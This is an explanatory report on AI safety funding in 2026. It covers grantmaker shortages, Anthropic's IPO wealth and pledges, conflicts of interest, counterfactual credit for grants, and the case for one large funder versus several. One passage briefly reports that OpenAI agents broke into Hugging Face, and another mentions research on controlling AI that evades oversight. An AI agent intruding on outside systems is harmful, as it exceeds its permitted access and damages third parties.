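A few recipients will get a large part of the new money. Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution, an alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is to receive $68 million over three years. These grants total about $298 million, or nearly 30% of $1 billion.

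### Who chooses the grants

Julian Hazell, who had recently left Coefficient's AI policy team, estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time. He had low confidence in the figure. Counting managers and advisers would raise it to perhaps 70 to 90. If 30 to 60 people direct $1.6 billion in 2026, they handle an average of $27–55 million each.

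Grantmaking workloads are uneven. About 30 of Coefficient's grant staff seem to focus on AI safety, which comes to roughly $33 million per person. The OpenAI Foundation has about two people for an expected $250 million, or roughly $125 million per person.

Luke Muehlhauser, who has chosen Coefficient's AI policy grants for a decade, appealed for more colleagues in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026). He expected a new grantmaker to direct over $30 million in the first year, and possibly over $100 million. He wrote that if Coefficient hired one person fewer, those millions would usually sit in an account for another year. Coefficient often filled fewer posts than planned, and it had extended the application deadline for this hiring round because too few people applied.

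Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes served as an SFF recommender, doubted that funders had to wait to give more money. He named five organisations he thought could each use another $10 million, including METR, which measures what AI systems can do. SFF's part-time recommenders moved millions to such groups after a month or two of work. He argued that Coefficient could do the same if this was easy, and that SFF was probably doing harm if it was hard.

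Muehlhauser replied that a good group may still be short of money because it wants more of its budget to come from other funders, its next project falls below Coefficient's standard, or its renewal is waiting for someone to investigate it. He also said that his team's new staff would spend most of their time finding gaps in the field and recruiting founders to fill them. This takes far longer per dollar than answering applications.

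This reply explains why Coefficient wants more staff, but only the renewals in the queue are clearly good work waiting for an investigator. The other cases reflect a choice about which grants are worth the time. Marcus Abramovitch, who had added up the FTX Future Fund's grants, made a related objection. He assumed that there were 1,400 people working on AI safety and 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers for each. If the average organisation had about ten people, each grantmaker would have about three grantees, many of them simple renewals. A Coefficient grantmaker answered that the field probably had more than 1,400 people, and that it was better to compare the number of grantmakers with everyone who might join the field if someone paid them.

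Another reader asked why Coefficient did not investigate grants less thoroughly instead of hiring. It has since done so to some extent. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator, and staff approved $10 million for a new institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking to him. The August total suggests that shorter investigations released a lot of money, but they also leave fewer chances to correct a mistaken judgement.

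Coefficient closed its open request for AI governance proposals to free staff for recruiting founders, so a stranger with an idea for a policy group now depends more on a grantmaker finding them. Muehlhauser says that many of the successful founders came from outside his staff's immediate networks. The staff may have more similar backgrounds. To show that beginners can do the job, he named four people his team had hired during or soon after university. A commenter replied that all four had been at Harvard or Oxford.

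80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* also warns that much of the new money might take years to spend. Its author used to work at Coefficient, the main funder of 80,000 Hours. Most of the public evidence for a shortage of grantmakers therefore comes from Coefficient and people close to it, though they are also the people who see the unfunded proposals.

### The new wealth at Anthropic and OpenAI

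Anthropic went public in November 2026. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* gives the price as $83 a share, which valued the company at around $1.5 trillion. The seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. An Associated Press story carried by KSL values that pledge at $112 billion, about 68 times what all the funders in the table expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

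The value of the founders' pledge rises and falls with Anthropic's share price. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $88.30 on Friday 20 November, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The pledge's value therefore fell within days from about $150 billion to $119 billion, a drop nearly twenty times the field's expected funding for the year.

Most of this wealth cannot reach charities yet. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35% after Anthropic publishes its first quarterly results in early 2027. After that they must commit in advance to the number of shares, the price and the date of each sale, and many must then wait 60 days. Many employees also cannot donate most of their shares before spring, so giving shares instead of cash would not avoid the delay.

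According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, up to 1.6 billion shares will become tradable in the first 76 days, and up to 3 billion more on a single date no later than mid-May 2027, 180 days after the prospectus. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these sales, or even the expectation of them, could lower the share price. Staff gifts may therefore lose value on the same dates that staff become free to make them.

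The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that Anthropic itself will also put 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at the listing price, into a Public Benefit Fund. The board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above an undisclosed baseline. The fund will be a wholly owned subsidiary, and Anthropic has yet to explain who will govern it.

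Anthropic also matches its employees' donations of shares. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that about half the staff take part and that some early employees received three dollars of matching money for each dollar they gave. The founders' pledge, the fund and the matching programme together cover roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares, or $300 billion. Subtracting the pledge and the fund ($112 billion and $75 billion) leaves about $113 billion for the matching programme, but the total is so rough that this figure could be off by tens of billions.

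A single foundation, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of OpenAI and can appoint its board. Olson values the stake at about $130 billion, which implies that OpenAI is worth about $500 billion. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, the stake would be worth $260 billion.

### How much might reach AI safety

Nobody has published a reliable forecast for AI safety alone. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion of philanthropic assets for all causes. If donors spent 10% of that a year, they would give $37 billion. In an interview, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith 2026), Berger compared that annual sum to four or five Gates Foundations, but said that he had "basically no idea" how much would come to Coefficient.

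A rough calculation shows how much depends on the donors' choices. Assume that the founders and employees, with the company's match, have $225 billion to give:

yearly AI safety money = $225 billion × share given away each year × share of that going to AI safety

| Given away each year | 5% to AI safety | 20% to AI safety | 50% to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.2 billion | $0.9 billion | $2.3 billion |
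| 10% | $1.1 billion | $4.5 billion | $11.3 billion |

Coefficient's mix is close to the one in the right-hand column, since AI makes up over $1 billion of the $2 billion it is on track to give in 2026. Anthropic's staff may spread their money more widely. Charities working on global poverty and animal welfare are preparing for these donations, and at least one founder plans to give to Trump Accounts, an American savings scheme for children.

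The upper row may overstate how fast donors will give. The OpenAI Foundation plans to give away $1 billion across all causes in 2026, which is under 1% of its stake. Staffing would also limit giving. At Coefficient's current $33 million per grantmaker, giving $4.5 billion a year would take about 136 grantmakers, more than twice the top of Hazell's estimate. New money for AI safety in 2027 will probably be closer to the $0.2–0.9 billion in the table than to the larger figures. Muehlhauser expects far more. He writes that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions into AI safety and governance over several years, though his total includes investments as well as grants.

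The calculation leaves out the Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic has said the fund might address AI's effect on jobs but will not pay for lobbying or political giving. It says its AI safety research will continue inside the company.

#### Who advises the new donors

An employee who suddenly has $20 million to give away can hire advisers, choose charities alone, or put the money in a donor-advised fund and decide later. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* names Coefficient, Longview, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project as advisers well placed to attract such donors. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient and that Longview has given to its publisher.

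Coefficient's partnerships team, which works with outside donors, grew from two people to ten in 2025. That year, Coefficient directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Much of its outside money so far has gone to global health. For AI, Muehlhauser expected about $1 billion from Good Ventures in 2026, plus money from other donors.

Personal ties, such as Karnofsky's to Coefficient and Anthropic, may also influence where donors give. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI laboratory combined. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and he does not expect it to dominate the new giving. But if many employees choose Coefficient or Longview, the field could gain hundreds of donors while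 largely the same grantmakers choose the grants.

### Money that depends on AI companies' shares

The effective number of funders would not capture the main weakness of this new money, which is its dependence on one company's share price. If twenty Anthropic employees each gave $100 million a year, the measure would count them as twenty funders. But if the shares lost half their value, as Meta's did in 2022, and each donor cut back in proportion, the field's annual funding would fall by $1 billion at once. Transformer reports that would-be buyers had trouble finding employees willing to sell before the listing, which suggests that many staff will keep their shares and remain exposed to this risk.

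Moskovitz's money is also exposed to the AI industry, though less so. Meta, the source of most of his fortune, builds AI models too. Anthropic's value has roughly quadrupled since February 2026, so his and Tuna's stake may now be worth $2 billion or more if their nonprofit vehicle has kept it. That would pay for about two years of Coefficient's AI grants at the current rate.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Her example is Redwood Research, which OpenAI asked to help investigate after a group of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025, before the new recommendation of more than $70 million. Berger says that groups like Redwood clearly would not exist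 without philanthropy.

Redwood's case shows dependence on donors more clearly than dependence on share prices. Good Ventures had about $10 billion before the listing, enough to keep funding Redwood if Anthropic's shares fell. The conflict of interest is also less direct than it looks, since the donors own no part of OpenAI, the company Redwood investigated. Damage to OpenAI's reputation might even raise the value of their Anthropic stake, but there is no evidence that this affected Redwood's work.

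The problem would be greater if Anthropic's staff paid for groups that examine Anthropic. The company's safety policy recommends reviews by independent bodies with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led the policy's latest revision, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could be a major source of donations to the kind of nonprofit that might do these reviews. A reviewer with no shares in Anthropic could still know that a damaging report would make its donors poorer.

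Groups that want to stop or slow AI development may receive little funding. Transformer quotes a forum user who expected donors from the industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her because it serves Anthropic's interests. Her accusation does not establish Coefficient's motive, since it rejects many proposals for other reasons.

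Tallinn, defending his own Anthropic shares, argued that the link between funding and share prices can help as well as harm. If share prices crashed after a slowdown in AI, funding would fall when the danger was also receding. But a serious accident or a new law could lower share prices while the danger was growing, leaving independent investigators with less funding when demand for their work was rising.

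### How the new money differs from FTX's

| | FTX in 2022 | Anthropic in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the money | An exchange that secretly used its customers' deposits | Shares in a listed company with real revenue |
| Donors | Four people from one business | Seven founders and up to several thousand staff of one company |
| Speed | $132 million approved in under four months | Most employees' shares locked until spring 2027 |
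| Signs of trouble | A collapse in little more than a week | A public share price and regular accounts |
| Demands for repayment | About $70 million recovered from over 50 nonprofits | Very unlikely for employees' own gifts |
| Donors' stake in an AI company | $500 million of Anthropic shares | Most of their wealth, and their jobs |

Fraud is a much smaller risk than it was with FTX. Anthropic had to file a public account of its business before it could sell shares, while the FTX Future Fund never disclosed even its endowment. Registration doesn't rule out fraud, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that regulators have neither approved nor disapproved of the shares.

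Grantees should also be safer from clawbacks. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the nonprofit SecureBio, pointed out that even if the whole AI industry collapsed, nobody could reclaim donations from shares that employees had legitimately earned. But Anthropic will own the Public Benefit Fund, so if the company became insolvent and the fund kept making gifts, creditors might challenge them under the same law that FTX's estate used. This is unlikely for a company worth over $1 trillion.

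A fall in the share price could still leave grantees without money they expected, as FTX's collapse did. Coefficient now cites the expected wave of donations as one reason to expand its grantees early, so that they will be ready to use the money. If the donations are late or small, these groups will have larger payrolls and the same main funder. Donors can remove much of this risk by selling shares as soon as the rules allow and paying grants in full at the start, but not by pledging to give away shares some day.

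The new money creates a greater conflict of interest than FTX's did. Bankman-Fried owned part of one AI company but did not run it. Anthropic's founders will hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and has no economic value, so they can give away 80% of their wealth and keep most of their power. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, limits that power because it can appoint the majority of the board. But a nonprofit that took the founders' money to study Anthropic would still be studying a company that its donors run.

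## How much of the field's growth these decisions caused

In 2014 two organisations, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, did almost all the world's AI safety work on a combined $1.75 million. Funders outside the AI companies expect to give about $1.6 billion in 2026. Moskovitz, Tallinn and the owners of FTX supplied most of the grants in the years between. Some of the work these donors paid for would have gone ahead without them, so their share of the money does not show how much of the growth they caused.

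### Yearly funding from 2014 to 2026

No published count covers the whole period, so the table below combines several. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (Farquhar 2017) estimates spending for 2014 to 2016 and forecasts it for 2017. It counts money in the year people did the work and includes teams inside companies. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* counts grants from the main funds linked to effective altruism in the year each fund made them, and excludes companies. A reader who reworked its chart listed yearly totals for 2015 to 2022. The overview also cites an estimate by 80,000 Hours for 2019 and a range by the philosopher Toby Ord for 2020.

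For 2023 and 2024, the grants column is the total of grants from Open Philanthropy, SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly makes small grants to individuals and new projects. The figures for 2025 and 2026 are based on Manifund's and Coefficient's numbers. Where the exact share is unavailable, the last column gives a minimum based on Open Philanthropy's largest known grants that year. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

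| Year | Other estimates | Grants made | Largest donors' share of the grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.75 | 0 | – |
| 2015 | 3.3 | 1.2 | Open Philanthropy, nearly all |
| 2016 | 6.6 | 6.6 | Open Philanthropy, at least 91% |
| 2017 | 9.1 (forecast) | 43.2 | Open Philanthropy, at least 78% |
| 2018 | – | 4.3 | No breakdown |
| 2019 | 40 | 63.8 | Open Philanthropy, about 86% |
| 2020 | 10–50 | 19.6 | No breakdown |
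| 2021 | – | 90.8 | Open Philanthropy, at least 64% |
| 2022 | – | 118.7 | Open Philanthropy 61%, FTX 27%, SFF 6% |
| 2023 | 125 (with companies and universities) | 80 | Open Philanthropy 57%, SFF 37% |
| 2024 | 450–750 | 197 | Open Philanthropy 85%, SFF 12% |
| 2025 | – | 505 | Coefficient 70% |
| 2026 (expected) | – | 1,643 | Coefficient 61% |

Both counts come to $6.6 million for 2016 only by coincidence. Farquhar added up the spending of more than 50 organisations, including $1.6 million inside companies. The grants total is almost all Open Philanthropy's money, mainly $5.5 million for a new centre at Berkeley that had barely begun to spend it.

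In 2017 the counts differ by a factor of almost five. *Timeline of AI safety* lists two Open Philanthropy grants from that year, $30 million for OpenAI and $3.75 million for MIRI, and the grants column includes the full amount of both. Without the OpenAI grant the total would be about $13 million, not far above Farquhar's forecast. The 2019 total probably includes the whole $55 million for the Georgetown centre. Spreading the OpenAI and Georgetown grants over the years they covered gives about $23 million in 2017, $14 million in 2018, $30 million in 2019 and $31 million in 2020. The large swings in the table come mostly from when Open Philanthropy signed large grants.

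The grants column also leaves out $665 million in cryptocurrency that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021. That gift was nearly twice the total of all the grants in the column from 2015 to 2022. Including it would cut Open Philanthropy's minimum share for 2021 from 64% to about 8%. But little of the money seems to have reached other groups. In 2025 the institute made eight grants totaling $7.08 million, according to Manifund.

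The figures for 2024 depend even more on definitions. Open Philanthropy's $168 million covers security and training as well as research, while its $46 million for 2023 comes from an outside count of its grants database, so some of the apparent tripling may come from counting different categories of spending. Open Philanthropy supplied 22–37% of the 2024 total if that total was the $450–750 million implied by its comparison with climate giving, and 85% if only the three funds are counted.

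### Why a share of dollars is not a share of growth

Suppose a field grows from $10 million to $20 million in a year, and one donor supplies $8 million of the increase, or 80%. If other funders would have paid for half of what the donor funded, the donor caused only $4 million of the growth, or 40%. But if one of the donor's grants founded the organisation that attracted the remaining $2 million, the donor may have caused all of the growth.

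Spending also overstates growth when the same work becomes more expensive. Farquhar noted that several key researchers had left nonprofits and universities for Google DeepMind and OpenAI. By his figures, such a move could raise a researcher's cost about tenfold, while the research might change much less. He allowed that a researcher might be worth ten times as much inside DeepMind, but budgets don't measure that.

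By Farquhar's figures, Future of Life Institute grants funded most of the field's growth in 2016. Spending doubled from $3.3 million in 2015 to $6.6 million in 2016. The institute had awarded about $7 million in 2015, and Farquhar assumed that grantees spent 37% of it in 2016, which is $2.6 million, or 79% of the increase. Most of it was Elon Musk's money, which the grants column omits.

### Credit for the first MATS grant

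A simple formula puts a number on counterfactual impact:

credit = result of the grant × chance that nobody else would have paid in time

The training programme MATS is a good test because a small grant had a large result. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative who wanted a summer programme to prepare software engineers for AI safety careers. The first cohort had five fellows, and MATS had no permanent full-time staff. According to Alexander Berger, it now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and admits 4–7% of applicants.

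The simplest measure of the result is the 100 people trained in each cohort. A stricter measure counts only those who would not otherwise have entered the field. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and security. If half of them would have done so anyway, the stricter count is 40 people per cohort.

| Chance that someone else would have paid in time | Credit, counting all 100 | Credit, counting 40 |
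|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 32 |
| 50% | 50 | 20 |
| 80% | 20 | 8 |

Open Philanthropy had few rivals in 2019. SFF gave $2.0 million in total that year, so a $250,000 grant would have used an eighth of its budget. The Long-Term Future Fund's median AI safety grant has been about $23,000. But five fellows and no staff might have needed much less than $250,000. A replacement chance of 20–50% seems more plausible than 80%, but this is a judgement, because nobody recorded what other options the students and funders had.

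The timing of a grant also matters. If another funder had stepped in two years later and the whole programme had run two years behind, the loss to date would be everything MATS produced in its two most recent years. Those are its largest cohorts, at least 400 people at the current size. So a grant that only brought a fast-growing project forward can still deserve a lot of credit.

Credit for separate contributions cannot be added up. MATS later received $457,000 from Open Philanthropy for a programme in London, and it has always needed mentors and organisers. Suppose three contributions were each essential to a cohort of 100 people, and each had a 20% chance of being replaced if it had been missing. Each would get credit for 80 people, making 240 in total. A funder that adds up the credit for all its successes can claim more than the field's actual growth, even if each claim is fair.

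Manifund has made a similar calculation for the $143,000 that its regrantors gave the research group Timaeus in 2023, treating the money as if it had bought a share in a company. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which won $160 million from Coefficient. On that valuation, the hypothetical share would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million. Manifund notes that this is more than the $5.2 million it has spent on all its regranting.

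The comparison assumes that nobody else would have started Timaeus. If there was a 50% chance that someone else would have paid, the credit drops to $3.8 million. The grant covers the whole budget by itself only if that chance was below about 32%. The calculation also values Timaeus by how much another funder, Coefficient, later gave to a merged organisation, which reflects Coefficient's confidence in the work rather than what the work achieved.

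### Whether another funder would have stepped in

Public records show the grants that organisations accepted, but seldom the offers they turned down or the funders they might have approached. The table shows what is on record for eight well-known groups. *As Concern Grows, Another Philanthropy-Backed AI Watchdog Launches* names the first backers of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell leads. The entry for the early Redwood grant relies on Longterm Wiki, a weak source that does not date the grant.

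| Organisation | First large grant on record | Later dependence | Other money on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | Open Philanthropy, $5.5 million, 2016 | $11 million more over five years from 2021 | Leverhulme Trust and Future of Life Institute |
| MATS | Open Philanthropy, $250,000, 2019 | $457,000 in 2022 and $245,000 in 2023 | None listed |
| Redwood Research | Open Philanthropy, over $9.4 million | Coefficient supplied about 99% of the listed money | SFF, $1.3 million, 2022 |
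| Epoch AI | Open Philanthropy, $6.9 million, 2023 | $68 million over three years, 2026 | None listed |
| Center for AI Safety | FTX, at least $6.5 million, 2022 | Open Philanthropy, $9.2 million in 2022–23 | SFF, for its sister advocacy group |
| METR, originally part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) | SFF, $2.2 million to ARC, 2022 | SFF, $325,000 for the METR team, 2023 | Open Philanthropy and FTX, $1.25 million each to ARC |
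| FAR.AI | Open Philanthropy, $460,000, 2023 | Over $30 million from several backers in 2025 | SFF and Schmidt Sciences |
| Ought | FTX, $5 million, 2022 | None after the collapse | SFF, 2023 |

SFF and Open Philanthropy often backed the same groups. SFF has supported three of the five organisations that *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* names as typical Open Philanthropy grantees (ARC, Redwood and MIRI), as well as the Center for AI Safety's sister group. This suggests that if one funder refused a strong applicant, the other could have been receptive, but it does not show that the other could have given as much. SFF gave Redwood $1.3 million in 2022, about a seventh of Open Philanthropy's early grant.

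The size of the second funder's budget matters even more when many grants are at stake. Suppose a donor supports ten projects at $1 million each, and one other funder has $1 million to spare. If the donor had dropped any one project, the other funder would have funded it, so the donor gets no credit for any single grant under the formula. But without the donor, nine of the ten projects would have gone unfunded. Open Philanthropy gave about $73 million to AI safety in 2022, and SFF gave about $7 million. Unless Tallinn gave more, SFF could have replaced a few of Open Philanthropy's grants that year only by turning away its own applicants.

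#### What happened to FTX's grantees

The collapse of FTX is the closest thing to an experiment, because it removed a large funder for reasons unrelated to the quality of its grantees. ARC, the Center for AI Safety, Lightcone, Ought and the forecasting group AI Impacts had all taken FTX money, and all five later received money from Open Philanthropy or SFF. Open Philanthropy recommended $5.16 million for the Center for AI Safety in November 2022, the month FTX failed, although it may have begun investigating the grant earlier.

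Successful groups are the easiest cases to find because they leave records. Nobody has published a count of how many FTX-funded projects closed. Smaller applicants had a harder time in 2023. The Long-Term Future Fund (2023), unsure of its own income, put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants it considered good enough to fund. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* (2025) calculated that grants for work on the long-term future, a category wider than AI, were still 13% lower in 2024 than in 2022.

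An established group that lost its funding in 2022 probably had a better than 50% chance of replacing it, while an unknown student's chance may have been closer to 20%. But the replacement money for established groups came mostly from Open Philanthropy and SFF, so the FTX collapse shows that one large donor could replace another. It provides almost no evidence that the field would have found the money if neither Moskovitz nor Tallinn had taken an interest.

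#### Proposals that officers draw out

The formula treats a grant as a request that a funder accepts or refuses. Jake Mendel, a member of Coefficient's technical safety team, thinks this misses most of what a grantmaker does. He says he spends most of his time trying to get better proposals, by writing calls for research, pitching ideas to promising researchers and urging applicants to be more ambitious. If he succeeds, no other funder could have approved the proposal, because it would not have existed without him. An extra officer can therefore affect excellent grants as well as borderline ones, although many people assume that any competent funder would approve the excellent ones.

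This is a good argument for a low replacement chance, but it also changes what the formula should count. A researcher whom an officer persuades to work on a new problem would otherwise have worked on something else, so the gain is the difference in value between the two projects. That difference is small if the researcher was already doing useful safety work.

It is hard to judge how much a grant contributed to the growth of Theorem, a company that develops tools to prove that AI-written code is correct. Theorem started as a research nonprofit with Open Philanthropy's support, and Mendel encouraged its team to aim higher. Coefficient Giving notes that the company now has the backing of Y Combinator, a startup investor. Investors might have funded Theorem from the beginning, or they might have become interested only because of the work the grant paid for.

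Other evidence from inside Coefficient suggests that excellent grants are less obvious than outsiders suppose. A former member of its governance team says that a grant can look obvious to an officer who has spent months on the subject and still take a lot of explaining before the chief executive approves it. He also saw plausible proposals fail because Coefficient had too few staff. If some of those proposals were good, a smaller funder would probably have missed some of the good ones that Coefficient funded.

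### Growth from companies, governments and public attention

Companies accounted for about a quarter of the field's spending in both 2016 and 2023. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, a London startup, cost $32 million a year in 2023, with a range of $19–54 million. This figure comes from guessing the size of each team, 25 to 95 people altogether, and multiplying by about twice the typical salary. It probably leaves out much of the computing power companies use for safety research, and it is very out of date, since LinkedIn listed only 164 Anthropic employees at the time.

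Governments began funding the field on a larger scale after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In April 2023 Britain announced £100 million (about $125 million) for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. That was more than Open Philanthropy and SFF together gave to AI safety that year, though the government did not have to spend it all at once. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million over two years, a quarter of which came from Open Philanthropy. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

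Public attention brought people and political support more than donations. Coefficient Giving says progress in AI has greatly increased the number of qualified researchers interested in safety and the political appetite for work on it. But when Manifund first compiled its list of funders in 2026, its staff were struck by how few were new. Apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big ones had long been in the field. *Announcing Trace* reports more than 700 funders in Manifund's grants database, but most of the recent growth in grants has come from the old donors.

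A rough calculation for 2023 starts with about $80 million from the three funds and about $45 million from companies, universities and individual donors. The field had spent only $1.75 million in 2014, so nearly all of this $125 million was growth. Open Philanthropy and SFF supplied $76 million, or 61% of the total. If other funders would have replaced between a fifth and a half of that $76 million, the two caused $38–61 million of the growth, or 30–49%. Counting just a quarter of Britain's £100 million as 2023 spending lowers the range to 24–39%.

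The range is too low if the donors helped to cause the growth elsewhere. Tallinn and Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and the British institute has hired people from courses that Open Philanthropy funded. The institute has also taken up Redwood's research on controlling AI systems that try to evade oversight. The range is too high if AI safety would have attracted new donors anyway once AI became impressive, as it attracted governments. The figures are consistent with giving the donors most of the credit for the field before 2022 and less than half since then.

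### Who reports the successes

Most accounts of successful grants come from the funders that made them or the people they fund. Coefficient told the stories of MATS, Redwood and Epoch AI in appeals to donors, and Manifund did the same for Timaeus. The former governance officer says many of Coefficient's most impressive achievements are too sensitive to describe, so an outsider must either trust the grantmakers or leave those cases out.

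Epoch AI won an award from a New York Times columnist, and the British government has cited its work. These are good reasons to think that Epoch's research is useful, but they do not show whether someone else would have funded it.

An audit of 17 AI safety training programmes found that none had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. None had followed up rejected applicants, and the programmes that discussed their counterfactual effect had only asked participants about it. MATS could check how many applicants who narrowly missed a place went into AI safety anyway. If most of them did, the stricter calculation's figure of 40 people per cohort would be too high.

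## One large funder or several

ARC and Lightcone survived the failure of FTX because other large funders remained, but no funder of similar size could step in if Coefficient Giving failed. In July 2026 Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, wrote that he would rather see two grantmakers of Coefficient's present size in 2027 than see Coefficient double in size.

Lewars founded Ultra Philanthropy, an advisory firm whose clients increasingly come from technology and AI, and he manages a global health fund. The firm and the fund could both gain if donors spread their money, and he told readers to discount his advice for that reason. He was also writing about all the causes Coefficient supports, and many of his examples come from global health, so his points need to be checked against AI safety funders.

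### The case for a second large funder

Lewars first argues that one program officer's judgement can decide whether a grantee survives. He has sat in strategy meetings where staff asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. He tests for concentration by asking whether another funder could supply most of a grantee's budget if the main one left. Some AI safety groups would fail this test. Coefficient's new recommendation for Redwood Research is about $35 million a year, more than SFF's expected total for 2026 and at least a tenth of Longview's.

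A second funder as large as Coefficient would help Redwood only if it also wanted to fund Redwood. If one funded technical research and the other funded policy, each grantee would still depend on a single funder. A group with two large funders could survive losing one, but it might avoid anything that either disliked.

Lewars also worries about blind spots, and thinks that able people in separate organisations will catch more mistakes than the same people in one office. Cari Tuna's account of her giving, in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, suggests that a single funder can make room for more than one view. For years she was glad that her staff worked on AI safety and trusted them to go ahead, though she did not fully share their sense of urgency. But she regrets how slowly they moved on lead poisoning after identifying it as a possible cause in 2019. They were slow partly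 because they waited for more research, and a delay like this by a dominant funder holds up most of its field.

Some mistakes have a simpler remedy than adding a second funder. Effective Ventures bought Wytham Abbey, a historic house, for £14.9 million in 2022 with Open Philanthropy's support, and sold it for £6 million in 2025. According to Lewars, the officer who assessed the grant also sat on the charity's board. He points out that Open Philanthropy could easily have removed the conflict by giving the assessment to a colleague.

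If one funder dominates, a scandal or a fall in its assets would hurt every grantee at once. A second grantmaker would protect the field against a scandal at Coefficient. It would offer less protection against a market crash if its money came from Anthropic shares, because Moskovitz and Tuna's wealth is also tied to technology companies.

Lewars doubts that one organisation can be good at making both $100 million grants and $100,000 grants, which need different speeds, checks and attitudes to risk. AI safety already has several sources of small grants. According to Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000, and BlueDot Impact and Manifund also make small grants quickly. Large grants have fewer sources. Only Coefficient, the OpenAI Foundation, Longview and Macroscopic expect to give at least $100 million to AI safety in 2026, and a single $50 million grant would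 use half of Macroscopic's budget. This supports Lewars's preference for another large funder over many more small ones.

His last comparison is with monopsony, a market with only one buyer. The only employer in a town can pay low wages, but Coefficient gains nothing by underpaying its grantees, and safety researchers can also work for companies or governments. The comparison better explains which projects people propose. Founders design projects that the main funder is likely to want, and smaller organisations often follow its assessments. Policy groups have fewer alternatives than researchers, since AI companies have little reason to fund work on laws that would restrain them.

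A copy of Coefficient would also share some of its limits. As a private foundation, Good Ventures cannot pay for election campaigns and faces tight restrictions on supporting lobbying. A second private foundation would face the same restrictions, but an individual donor could fund both campaigns and lobbying.

#### The case for sharing one grantmaker

Tuna argues for a grantmaker that many donors can use. When she and Moskovitz began giving, they found little help for donors who had no cause in mind, so instead of hiring staff for Good Ventures, they built an organisation that others could share. She has noticed that new donors are reluctant to build their own foundations and strategies, which can feel "very duplicative". Coefficient lets them start giving without first spending years assembling a staff.

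Warren Buffett made a similar choice in 2006, when he pledged most of his giving to the Gates Foundation instead of setting up his own. Many people praised him for putting results before ego. Lewars thinks a separate foundation would have been better for grantees. Buffett has since left the Gates Foundation out of his estate plans and his mid-year gifts for 2026, though Lewars does not claim that concentration was the main reason.

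One organisation can also grow only so fast. Lewars doubts that any large grantmaker can more than double its giving in a year, and Coefficient is on track to double its total in 2026, from about $1 billion to $2 billion. Coefficient could not quickly grow enough to give away the tens of billions a year that all causes together may receive. But new money for AI safety in 2027 will probably stay below $1 billion, and Coefficient's AI grants have grown by more than $600 million this year. Limited capacity is therefore a much weaker reason to want several funders in AI safety than in philanthropy as a whole.

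### How the unilateralist's curse works

Every additional funder gives a harmful project one more chance to find money. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explained why this happens even when everyone means well. When several people can each act alone and each may misjudge the action, the most optimistic person decides for everyone. In the mid-19th century, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did, thinking that a few would do little harm, and the rabbits went on to ruin large areas of farmland.

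In their model, each of *N* people estimates a project's value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If each has a chance *p* of wrongly approving a harmful project, then:

chance that at least one approves it = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If the project's true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each person has a 16% chance of approving it, and the chance that at least one of four people approves it is about 50%. Nobody in the model is biased, since their estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. As the group grows, the average estimate gets closer to the truth, but the highest estimate gets further above it.

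If each funder has a 5% chance of mistakenly giving a grant to a particular harmful project, the chance that at least one does is 23% with five independent funders and 54% with fifteen.

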